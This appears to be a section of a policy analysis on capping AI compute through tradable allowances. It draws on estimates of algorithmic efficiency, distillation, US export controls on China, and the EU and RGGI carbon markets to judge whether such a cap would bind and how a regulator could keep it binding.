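Here C is physical compute in FLOP, and A is an index of algorithmic efficiency that equals 1 in a base year. If A rises to 3, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP produces a model that would have taken 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train in the base year.

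To estimate how fast A grows, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests) into a single capability scale. They then assumed that a model's capability S depends on its training compute as

S = k ln C + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, while k averaged 0.168. Since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6, a developer could reach the same capability a year later with a sixth of the compute. The estimate of k comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models, and the yearly gain ranges from nothing to 50-fold depending on the family.

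Other estimates are just as far apart. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, gives a best guess of tenfold a year in its essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and 50-fold. The guess includes post-training, in which developers refine a model after its main training run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two- to sixfold. The highest figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given capability. That method measures how little compute followers need to catch up, so it probably also picks up what they learn from the leaders' models.

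Much of the improvement may come from data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of seven model designs and seven public data sets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP of training compute, the newest data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newest design cut it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both cut it by a factor of 15 over the six years, or about 1.57 a year, far less than the factor of 44 that multiplying the two figures would give. Patel and Han add that data quality may matter less for large models, and that many design changes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible.

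A compute cap would leave most of this work alone. Filtering web pages takes some computation, but far less than the training it saves.

### How far progress depends on scale

An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions responsible. They removed modern components from a small transformer, the design behind today's language models, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM, an older design, reduced it by a factor of 7.9.

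They then trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their estimate of the compute budget of a notable model in 2023, gives the following breakdown.

| Source of the gain | Saving in compute | Grows with scale? |
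|---|---|---|
| Switch from LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | Yes |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold | Yes |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6-fold | No |
| Total | About 3,360-fold | |

The total works out to about 2.1-fold a year. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, by contrast, a decade of better algorithms might have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 20, less than the 32-fold improvement that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to hardware over ten years.

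If they are right, a cap that kept training runs small would also slow the efficiency gains that weaken the cap. But a cap on total compute might not keep runs small, because a developer could use most of its allowances on one large run. The finding also casts some doubt on Bornstein and Bedi's hope that small companies will profit from being efficient, because the companies with the most compute would gain most from new algorithms.

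The evidence has large gaps. The biggest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM results span about five orders of magnitude of compute. The study did not test changes in data or any technique invented after 2023. Epoch AI points out that models improved in the year before its essay without much growth in training compute. Better data explains that improvement more easily than scale does. A regulator might expect a cap to slow algorithmic progress somewhat, but should not count on it.

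### Replacing compute with researchers

A developer that is short of allowances could hire more people to design better experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how well researchers can replace compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which companies increase compute per researcher when researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute. Researchers and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case having more of one is of limited use without the other.

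Their first version relates research compute K and staff H to pay w and the price of compute r:

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

The second version gives the opposite answer to the first. It uses the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Each of these experiments needs more compute as models grow, so the equation gains a term for training compute.

| Data used | σ, compute in FLOP | σ, compute in frontier-size experiments |
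|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different method for compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that researchers cannot replace experiments at all. If allowances doubled the price of compute, companies would cut compute per researcher by 83% with a σ of 2.58, but not at all with a σ of zero.

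The versions differ because of how prices moved. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and companies used more of it per researcher, as if they were substituting compute for staff. But models grew so quickly that the price of a frontier-size experiment rose faster than researchers' pay. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, which suggests they could not do without the experiments.

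Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year. The second version therefore assumes that the number of frontier-size experiments never changed. It also has training compute on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why it fits the data so closely. The first version's result depends on how they calculate compute prices. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but the 0.89 in the last row falls on the other side of 1.

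The second version seems closer to how developers work. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Epoch AI also says in *Keeping up with the GPTs* that experiments take up most of AI companies' compute spending. If a cap covers experiments, human researchers can probably make up for only part of the lost compute.

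AI systems that do research complicate this, because they run on chips and would need allowances themselves. Better algorithms let the same allowances run more of them, and they could then improve the algorithms further. Whitfill and Wu ask whether this loop could accelerate while compute stays fixed, which is the situation a binding cap would create. If σ is above 1, it could, provided that

φ + λ > 1

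where φ measures how much past progress helps further progress and λ measures how well research divides among many workers. If σ is below 1, the shortage of compute holds the loop back unless φ alone exceeds 1, which they consider implausible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that a shortage of training compute could also slow the loop, separately from a shortage of compute for experiments.

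### Inference in place of training

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to these models helped as much as a tenfold increase in the compute for main training runs, though each answer takes considerably more compute. Developers have already shifted compute toward such models. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

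A developer could avoid Christoph's cap on training by training a smaller model and running it for longer on each question. Under a cap on all compute, the extra inference would need allowances too, but some of it would be hard to detect. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a cluster of only a few chips.

### Learning from a stronger model

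Distillation lets one developer benefit from compute that another has already used. In an early case that Epoch AI describes, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took 3% as much compute to train. Such large savings are probably limited to narrow tasks or small models. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones, scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, fell as the models got smaller.

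| Model | Active parameters | GPQA score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 71.5% |
| Large distilled model | 32 billion | 62.1% |
| Medium distilled model | 14 billion | 59.1% |
| Small distilled model | 7 billion | 49.1% |
| Smallest distilled model | 1.5 billion | 33.8% |

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that distillation can probably reduce a developer's compute needs several-fold, but not tenfold, across a broad range of abilities.

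If a teacher model is trained under the same cap as the models that learn from it, its developer hands in allowances for it, and later developers can use it to train their own models with few allowances. The cap still holds, but developers get more capability from each allowance. If the teacher comes from a country without a cap, nobody hands in allowances for it.

### Chips and countries outside the cap

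The two-method example shows the effect of leakage. Suppose developers move 10 units of output to a country without a cap and produce them there with the heavy method. They then need only 23 units of light capacity, instead of 40, to make the other 90 units under a cap of 76, and the allowance price falls from $30 to about $21.70. Counted compute stays at 76, but total compute rises to 86.

Barnett lists several ways chips could escape control. Companies could smuggle them, governments could stockpile them before an agreement or keep them in secret military sites, and developers could spread one training run over many clusters, each too small to attract monitoring. Most AI computing power is still in a few large data centres, but he warns that a small uncovered share could be enough for a dangerous training run. The same share would hardly matter to a scheme that aims only to save energy.

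A government could discourage developers from relocating by requiring allowances for AI services sold to its residents, wherever the chips are. Irwin and colleagues propose collecting their token tax this way. The requirement would cover inference for domestic customers, but developers could still train models abroad without allowances.

### What export controls on China show

The closest thing to a trial of scarce compute is the US export controls on China. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and of chipmaking equipment, as Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues recount in *Beyond DeepSeek*. The controls included no allowances or cap, but they left Chinese developers with far less compute than their American rivals. In 2025, according to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu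 AI combined.

Chinese developers nevertheless stayed close to the American frontier. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its very rough guess for OpenAI's o1, which R1 matched on some benchmarks, is 4 × 10²⁵. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

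The gap may have been smaller in 2026. Epoch AI reports that on the same index, the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Anyone can download an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model keeps control of it. Benchmarks may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests whose questions developers could not see.

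The lag also varies by skill and over time. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on key benchmarks. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which a leading company pulls ahead with an advance, then the others work out what it did and close the gap.

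General progress in algorithms does not easily explain such short lags. A developer with a tenth of the compute needs tenfold better efficiency to match a rival's earlier model. If efficiency improves threefold a year, that takes about 25 months, and at tenfold a year it takes 12. Doing it in seven months would require gains of about 52-fold a year, close to MIRI's estimate for catching up. Either the gap in training compute was often smaller than tenfold, or followers had help from the leaders.

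Researchers disagree about how much of that help came from distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the output of its Claude models. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way, while about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. It considers distillation the most convincing explanation for how companies with little compute keep up. But it also cites Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, who argues that good reasoning usually requires developers to run large-scale reinforcement learning themselves. If distillation reduced the compute they needed by a factor of four, Chinese developers would still have had to reduce it by another factor of 2.5 to close a tenfold gap.

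Export controls are an imperfect guide to the effects of a compute cap. Chinese companies could smuggle chips or rent them through cloud services, so they had more compute than the rules intended. They could also copy American companies that faced no limit. If a cap covered every leading developer, none of them would have uncapped competitors to copy, and progress might slow by more than the Chinese experience suggests. A cap in one country would resemble the export controls more closely, except that the country would be restricting its own developers.

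### Efficiency and demand in the worked example

If better algorithms cut the allowances needed per unit of output by 25% in the two-method example, the heavy method needs 0.75 and the light method 0.3. Developers can then make all 100 units with the heavy method using 75 allowances. That is below the cap of 76, so the allowance price drops from $30 to zero. The fortieth unit of light capacity cost $21 to build but now earns only $3, so developers that expected the better algorithms would not have built it.

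If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year and demand stays constant, the cap goes slack after

t = ln(100/76) / ln g

years. With threefold gains, that is a quarter of a year, or three months.

Demand is unlikely to stay constant. If it grows by a factor of d each year, the compute that developers would use without a cap is

N(t) = 100 × (d/g)ᵗ

and the ratio of the two growth rates decides what happens. If demand doubles each year while efficiency triples, the cap of 76 lasts about eight months. If demand quadruples, uncapped use rises by a third each year and the cap becomes tighter.

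Demand for AI output is currently growing faster than efficiency. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. These figures already reflect better algorithms, so they correspond to the ratio d/g, not to d alone. If compute use grows 2.5-fold a year while efficiency triples, demand for output must be growing about 7.5-fold. Bornstein and Bedi describe a similar pattern in energy, where Google cut its emissions per AI prompt more than 30-fold, yet emissions from AI kept rising because people used it more.

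Some of this demand is a rebound effect, because efficiency makes AI cheaper. Suppose the cost of output falls by a factor of g and customers respond with an elasticity of e, so that they buy gᵉ times as much. Each unit needs 1/g as much compute, so total compute use changes by a factor of

gᵉ⁻¹

With threefold gains, developers would use 73% more compute if e is 1.5 and 42% less if e is 0.5. A fixed cap is therefore more likely to stop constraining developers in a mature market, where lower prices bring in few new customers.

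### Holding effective compute constant

AI capability can keep growing even when a compute cap binds tightly. Whether the cap binds depends on both demand and efficiency. Once it binds, physical compute is fixed, and effective compute grows only as fast as efficiency improves.

That could still be a considerable slowdown. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) breaks the growth of effective compute, about 11-fold a year, into three yearly factors: 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms. A cap that froze physical compute would remove the first two factors and leave threefold yearly growth, assuming that algorithms improved as fast as before.

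To stop the growth altogether, the regulator would have to shrink the cap as fast as efficiency improved:

C(t) = C(0) / gᵗ

With threefold gains each year, a cap of 76 would fall to 25.3 after one year, 8.4 after two and 2.8 after three. In the example, the smaller cap has the same effect as the original. After a year, each allowance covers three times as much output, so its price triples to $90 and developers again want 40 units of light capacity.

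The table shows how much depends on the estimate of efficiency. The third column assumes constant demand.

| Yearly gain | Source | A fixed cap of 76 goes slack after | Cap after one year that keeps effective compute constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | Patel and Han | 7.3 months | 48 |
| 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues | 4.4 months | 36 |
| 3-fold | *From AGI to ASI* | 3 months | 25 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 1.8 months | 13 |
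| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 1.4 months | 7.6 |
| 60-fold | MIRI | 0.8 months | 1.3 |

Shrinking the cap cannot work forever. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 8,000 H100s for a year. If efficiency tripled every year, a single H100 could achieve the same result in a year of training after about eight years of such gains, or after about four if efficiency rose tenfold every year. Barnett expects control of compute to become infeasible at around that point. These estimates hold only if gains at large scale carry over to small runs, and results from Gundlach and colleagues make that doubtful.

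Barnett would therefore also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Governments could track the fairly small number of leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work. That would be much more intrusive than a market in allowances, and it would lose most of its effect once AI systems could do the research.

### Whether a regulator could measure efficiency

A regulator that wanted to hold effective compute constant would need a reliable figure for g, which existing methods do not provide. Ho and colleagues get yearly gains of fourfold, fivefold or 20-fold depending on which Llama family they use to estimate the benefit of compute, and they don't know why the newest family gives such a high figure.

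Part of the problem is that efficiency has no natural baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that all use the mixture-of-experts design. Their efficiency rises by 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but stays constant at twice that of an ordinary transformer. Both figures are correct, so a law that tied the cap to efficiency would have to specify the baseline.

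A fixed test would at least be consistent. One example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100s. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach uses the results to study algorithmic progress but notes that the contest misses gains that appear only at scale and that entrants tailor their methods to the test.

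A sudden change in the pace of AI progress would be easier to notice than to confirm. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none. A regulator could use a reported acceleration as a reason to investigate, but it would be reckless to cut the cap automatically in response.

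An allowance scheme would improve the data on efficiency. Epoch AI says much of the uncertainty arises because outsiders often don't know how much compute a model took to train. A regulator would have audited figures, and it could require developers to retrain a few reference models every year with their latest methods. But higher measured efficiency would mean fewer allowances, so developers would have a reason to hold back their best methods.

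Errors in estimating efficiency gains would also compound. If the regulator cut the cap to a third each year, expecting efficiency to triple, but efficiency rose sixfold, effective compute would double every year and reach eight times its original level after three years. If the regulator assumed sixfold gains but efficiency only tripled, effective compute would fall to an eighth of its original level over the same period. Both rates are well within the range of current estimates, so a regulator could slow the growth of effective compute but could not reliably hold it constant.

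## Setting a cap that binds and keeping it binding

A regulator that cannot measure efficiency precisely still has to decide how many allowances to issue. It must forecast how much compute developers would use without a cap, choose a cut that serves the scheme's aim, publish caps for later years, and decide in advance how those caps will change if the forecast is wrong. Carbon regulators have often forecast wrongly. The European Union and a group of north-eastern American states both started their carbon markets with caps above actual emissions.

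### From a forecast to a cap

Forecasts of compute use vary widely depending on which current growth rate is used. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Growiec and colleagues report that the total compute devoted to training and running frontier models doubles every six months, or grows fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* suggested that training compute could grow fivefold a year for another year or two, because developers can move chips from other work to training. The table shows the effect of two caps after two years if developers use 100 units now.

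| Growth in uncapped use | Use after two years | Cap of 500 | Cap of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 625 | Cuts use by 20% | Slack |
| Fourfold a year | 1,600 | Cuts use by 69% | Cuts use by 38% |
| Fivefold a year | 2,500 | Cuts use by 80% | Cuts use by 60% |

A regulator that relied on the middle forecast and wanted a cut of 38% would issue 1,000 allowances, which could end up worthless. The lower forecast is quite plausible. Larger orders of chips, buildings and power equipment take longer to fill, and Epoch AI assumes that each tenfold increase in a developer's stock of compute adds a year to the wait. If each tenfold increase took a year longer than it does now, fourfold growth would drop to about 2.4-fold.

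The safest way to make a cap bind is to base it on the low forecast and accept that allowances will be very expensive if growth is high. A price ceiling, discussed below, can limit that expense.

How far to lower the cap depends on the regulator's aim. To reduce emissions, the regulator should lower it until avoiding another unit of compute costs as much as the harm that unit would do. In the two-method example, where each unit does $30 of harm, that means a cap of 76. To slow growth, the regulator chooses a growth rate for the cap instead of a level. If the aim is to prevent dangerous training runs, total compute may be the wrong quantity to limit.

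The cap's path has to cover the life of the equipment. If a chip takes a year to arrive and then works for five, its buyer needs some idea of the allowance price six years ahead. But over six years, fourfold annual growth leads to about 17 times as much compute as 2.5-fold annual growth, so any number of allowances that a regulator announced today for 2032 would be close to a guess. The regulator can still commit to a rule, such as withholding allowances whenever their price falls below a stated level.

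### How Europe's cap went slack

The EU's first trading period, from 2005 to 2007, was a trial. Member states proposed their own totals and relied largely on companies' estimates, because nobody had audited figures for each plant. The first audited figures, published in spring 2006, showed that companies had received about 2.1 billion allowances for 2005 and emitted about 2.01 billion tonnes, a surplus of roughly 4%. The price had reached about €30 in April, and it halved within days. Companies could not bank allowances for use after 2007, so the price was close to zero by the end of that year.

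For the second period, from 2008 to 2012, regulators had audited data and set a tighter cap. Then the recession cut industrial output. Companies also used over a billion credits from projects outside Europe to cover their emissions. By 2013, the surplus had reached about 2.1 billion allowances, more than a year's emissions. The price, which had been close to €30 in mid-2008, briefly fell below €3. It stayed above zero this time because companies could bank allowances and expected them to become scarcer later.

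The repair took most of a decade. The EU first postponed the sale of 900 million allowances planned for 2014–2016, a measure that the European Parliament initially voted down. In 2019, it started the Market Stability Reserve, which uses a formula to adjust how many allowances are auctioned. Every year, the European Commission counts the allowances in circulation, which are those companies hold beyond what they have needed so far. If there are more than 833 million, the Commission withholds some from the next year's auctions and puts them in the reserve. If there are fewer than 400 million, it releases 100 million from the reserve.

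A 2018 reform doubled the share of surplus allowances that the Commission withholds, from 12% to 24%, and provided for the Commission to cancel most of the allowances in the reserve. The price rose from about €8 to about €25 that year, before the reserve had withheld any allowances. In January 2023 the EU cancelled about 2.5 billion allowances, and in February the price passed €100 for the first time.

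The surplus was still about 1.15 billion allowances at the end of 2024, so the Commission withheld about 276 million between September 2025 and August 2026. The cap itself falls every year, from about 1.39 billion in 2024 to just under 1.2 billion in 2026.

### The American states' loose first cap

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) caps emissions from power stations in a group of north-eastern US states. The states based the first cap on forecasts from the mid-2000s, when planners expected emissions to grow. Instead, cheap shale gas displaced coal and oil, and electricity demand weakened. By 2012, the cap was almost 80% above emissions.

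| Scheme and year | Cap | Emissions | Allowance price |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2005 | 2.1 billion tonnes | 2.01 billion tonnes | About €30 at its peak in 2006 |
| EU, 2013 | 2.08 billion tonnes | 1.91 billion tonnes | About €4–5 |
| RGGI, 2009 | 188 million short tons | 124 million short tons | $2.05–3.51 |
| RGGI, 2012 | 165 million short tons | 92 million short tons | $1.93 |
| RGGI, 2014 | 91 million short tons | About 86 million short tons | $4.00–5.21 |

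The $1.93 in 2012 was the auction's reserve price, the lowest bid the states would accept. Without it, the price would probably have been close to zero.

In 2014, the states cut the cap by 45%, to 91 million short tons, and scheduled further cuts of 2.5% a year. Companies had banked so many allowances that these cuts alone would not have made the cap bind, so the states also subtracted about 140 million allowances from the caps for 2014 to 2020. The price began to rise in March 2013, at the first auction after the states announced the plan and nine months before the new cap took effect.

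The price reached $7.50 in late 2015, fell to $2.53 by mid-2017, and recovered after the states agreed to another round of cuts. From June 2024 to September 2025, every auction cleared between $19 and $26. In July 2025 the states announced that the cap would fall by about 8.5 million short tons a year from 2027 to 2033.

A recession, cheap gas and poor data had little to do with carbon policy, but they led both schemes to give out too many allowances. A compute regulator could avoid the problem of poor data by collecting audited figures for a year before it sets a cap. Larsen and Dean would begin their scheme with audited disclosures, and they think robust auditing could limit errors to about 6% even if developers tried to deceive the auditors.

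If developers expect the cap to depend on the use they report during a reporting year, they gain by running chips that would otherwise sit idle. The regulator could instead base its forecast on the number of chips, or on use from before it announced the scheme.

### Whether low prices changed investment

Bayer and Aklin (2020), in *The European Union Emissions Trading System reduced CO2 emissions despite low prices*, found that the scheme cut emissions by about 1.2 billion tonnes between 2008 and 2016, or 3.8% of the EU's total emissions. They compared sectors inside the scheme with an estimate of what those sectors would have emitted without it. They suggest that companies made these cuts because they expected the EU to tighten the cap later.

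*Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2024) compared French manufacturers in the scheme with similar ones outside it. Those in the scheme cut emissions by 14–16%, with no detectable fall in output, and seem to have done so by investing in cleaner production.

Innovation is more relevant to AI, because compute-saving methods are the counterpart of cleaner plants. *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) found that the European scheme raised low-carbon patenting by about 10% among the companies it covered. These companies held a small share of Europe's low-carbon patents, so the total rose by only about 1%.

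The evidence from RGGI is harder to interpret. Murray and Maniloff (2015), in *Why Have Greenhouse Emissions in RGGI States Declined?*, estimated that emissions would have been 24% higher without the scheme. This effect is large for a price of a few dollars, and some of it may come from how the states spent the auction revenue, or from power stations that moved production to neighbouring states.

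A higher and steadier price changed the technology mix much faster. Britain added its own tax to the European allowance price in 2013 and raised it to £18 a tonne in 2015. Coal's share of British electricity fell from 22% in 2015 to 9% in 2016. Much of the fall came from running existing gas plants more and coal plants less, but the higher price also gave coal plant owners a reason to close their plants.

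A weak cap can therefore encourage cheap improvements, especially if companies expect it to tighten, but it is much less likely to stop a company from building something it badly wants. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre over $500 million, more than 5% of its total value, and that a company should be willing to pay at least twice the usual American price for electricity to open a year sooner. So an allowance price that doubled the electricity bill would do little to slow construction, though it could change which methods developers use.

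### Price floors, ceilings and automatic adjustment

The regulator can set a reserve price and refuse to sell allowances below it, so fewer enter the market when demand is weak. It can also set a price ceiling and sell extra allowances at that price when demand is strong.

In the two-method example, suppose the regulator issues 76 allowances before it knows whether demand will be 80, 100 or 120 units, but developers learn demand before they build. The table compares the cap alone with the same cap with a price floor of $25 and a price ceiling of $40.

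| Demand | Cap alone: price | Cap alone: light capacity | With floor and ceiling: price | With floor and ceiling: light capacity | With floor and ceiling: compute used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | $13.30 | 6.7 | $25 | 30 | 62 |
| 100 | $30 | 40 | $30 | 40 | 76 |
| 120 | $46.70 | 73.3 | $40 | 60 | 84 |

With weak demand, the floor leaves 14 allowances unsold and more than quadruples investment in the light method. With strong demand, the regulator sells eight extra allowances. Developers also face less risk, because the price varies by $15 instead of $33.

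RGGI uses a milder version of both. When the price reaches a trigger, about $18.20 in 2026, the states sell extra allowances, but only up to 10% of the cap. If the price falls below about $8.40, most of the states withhold up to 10%. Both triggers rise by 7% a year. The old reserve price is lower still, at about $2.70 in 2026. The states plan to replace the lower trigger and the old reserve price with a single floor of $9 in 2027.

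A price floor for compute allowances would have to rise much faster than 7% a year. Suppose better algorithms cut the allowances needed per unit of output to a third of their current level. Switching a unit of output to the light method would then save 0.2 allowances instead of 0.6, and at a floor of $25 that saving would be worth $5 instead of $15. To preserve the incentive, the regulator would have to triple the floor to $75.

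The European reserve responds to the number of spare allowances instead of the price, which makes it slow. The Commission counts the allowances at the end of December and adjusts auctions from the following September, so a surplus that appears in January starts to reduce auctions 20 months later. That delay is tolerable for power stations, but a fixed compute cap could stop binding within months. A reserve price would take effect at the next auction, so a compute regulator should probably prefer a price rule and hold auctions often.

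Price floors have gaps too. A reserve price does not apply to allowances the regulator gives away, and companies can still trade allowances they already hold below that price. The regulator also has to cancel unsold allowances eventually, or they will loosen a later cap.

The regulator must also decide whether developers can bank allowances, that is, save them for later years. Europe's allowance price stayed above zero after 2008 because companies could bank allowances. But a compute allowance saved for a year might do three times as much work, so developers would have a strong reason to hoard. They could then use several years' allowances on one very large training run. A regulator worried about such runs could make allowances expire after a year or two.

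### Prices or quantities

A regulator could also set only a price, by taxing compute, and let developers decide how much to use. Martin Weitzman compared the two approaches in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). If the regulator knows every cost, a tax and a cap can achieve the same result. If it has to choose before it knows what cuts will cost, the better choice depends on two slopes. One, c, is how quickly the cost of the last unit cut rises as developers cut more. The other, h, is how quickly the harm from the last unit used rises as they use more. With straight-line costs and harms, a tax is better than a cap by

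σ²(c − h) / (2c²)

where σ² measures the uncertainty about costs. If the result is negative, the cap is better. So the rule is to fix the price when costs rise more steeply than harm, and to fix the quantity when harm rises more steeply than costs.

First suppose that harm rises steadily with use, at $30 for every unit of compute. This reasonably describes the harm from electricity use and emissions. In the two-method example, a $30 tax and a cap of 76 have the same effect if costs turn out as expected. Now suppose the cost of cutting each unit is equally likely to be $10 higher or $10 lower than expected. Under the cap, developers use 76 units in either case, and the allowance price is $40 when the cost is higher and $20 when it is lower. Under the tax, they use 88 units when the cost is higher and 64 when it is lower.

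The tax is better here. Average harm is the same under both policies, but under the tax developers cut more when cutting is cheap, which saves an average of $60. The formula gives the same answer with σ = 10, h = 0 and c = 0.83, where c is 0.83 because the cost of the last unit cut rises by about 83 cents with each further unit. If the harm from each extra unit instead rose by $2.50 with each further unit, the cap would be better by $120.

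The second view is that compute does little harm up to some threshold and a great deal beyond it, for example because enough of it would let developers build an AI system that nobody can control. Suppose that using more than 80 units causes $1,200 of harm and using less causes none. A cap of 76 always keeps use below the threshold. Under the $30 tax, use exceeds the threshold half the time, which adds $600 of expected harm to save $60. A firm cap is clearly better here, and the regulator should not sell unlimited allowances at a price ceiling.

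This argument depends on knowing roughly where the threshold is. If it is equally likely to be anywhere between 60 and 100 units, each extra unit in that range has a one-in-40 chance of crossing it and adds $30 of expected harm. That is the same as steady harm, so the tax is again better by $60. Uncertainty about the threshold weakens the usual case for a fixed cap, unless the regulator cares more about avoiding a disaster than about the average result, as it probably should if the disaster would be irreversible.

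The threshold may also apply to the size of a single training run, which a cap on total compute does not limit.

### Whether Plan A's cap would bind

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the United States and China reach their agreement in 2029. The participating countries later limit the production of robots and compute to "'only' 4x annual growth". By 2032, the American cap is 80 million robots and chips with the combined speed of 5 billion H100s. Allowances are scarce by then, and the right to build one robot costs about $200,000.

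Plan A's fourfold cap applies to chips and robots, and the economy roughly doubles each year as a result. 80,000 Hours interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The interview's summary seems to give a different limit, saying that countries use cap-and-trade on compute to hold growth to one doubling a year. In the interview itself, Kokotajlo is describing economic growth, which the same passage puts at around 85% a year, a little less than a doubling.

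If frontier compute is now doubling every six months, it is growing fourfold a year, and a cap that grew at the same rate would leave the trend unchanged. Suppose such a cap starts 20% above current use. If uncapped use grows fourfold a year, the cap stays 20% above it and never binds. If uncapped use grows fivefold a year, the cap binds after about ten months, and if it grows 2.5-fold, the cap becomes looser each year.

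The figure for 2032 leads to a similar conclusion. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimated that a national American project could assemble about 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. If the country's stock grew fourfold a year from there, it would pass 5 billion before the end of 2031. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, it would be about 2.6 billion at the end of 2032, and the cap would not bind.

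Electricity could also run short before allowances do. At 700 watts each, 5 billion H100s would draw 3,500 gigawatts, about seven times the average electricity use of the United States today. Even if chips did five times as much work per watt, the same amount of computing would need more electricity than the country uses.

Plan A's cap binds in the scenario because AI systems and robots are building factories and power stations by then. Kokotajlo expects the number of AI workers to grow as fast as factories can produce chips and robots, perhaps doubling twice a year, and governments intervene when the economy starts growing faster than they are comfortable with. The cap would do little to slow AI before this explosive growth begins. Plan A uses limits on research and capability to do that. A fourfold limit would probably be too weak as a model for a cap in 2027.

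The plan includes one trigger that governments would set in advance. Consumer chips, such as those in game consoles, are outside the cap at first because they are hard to use for training advanced AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, governments might cap these chips too, or require designs that cannot train AI, if production seemed likely to reach about twice the current level. A trigger like this lets chip companies know what to expect, although "might" leaves a good deal of room for lobbying.

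### Ceilings on training runs, countries and shares

Some treaty proposals limit the size of each training run. One draft treaty on the prohibition of dangerous AI would ban systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above 10²¹. The agreement that MIRI proposed in November 2025 has the same upper limit. About 80 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. The largest training runs use around a thousand times that much compute, so the limit would bind immediately and very tightly.

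These ceilings fit the threshold view of harm better than a cap on total compute does, but they do not limit the total. A developer could train a hundred models just below the ceiling and use any amount of compute to run them. A developer that stays below the ceiling also cannot sell the difference to another developer.

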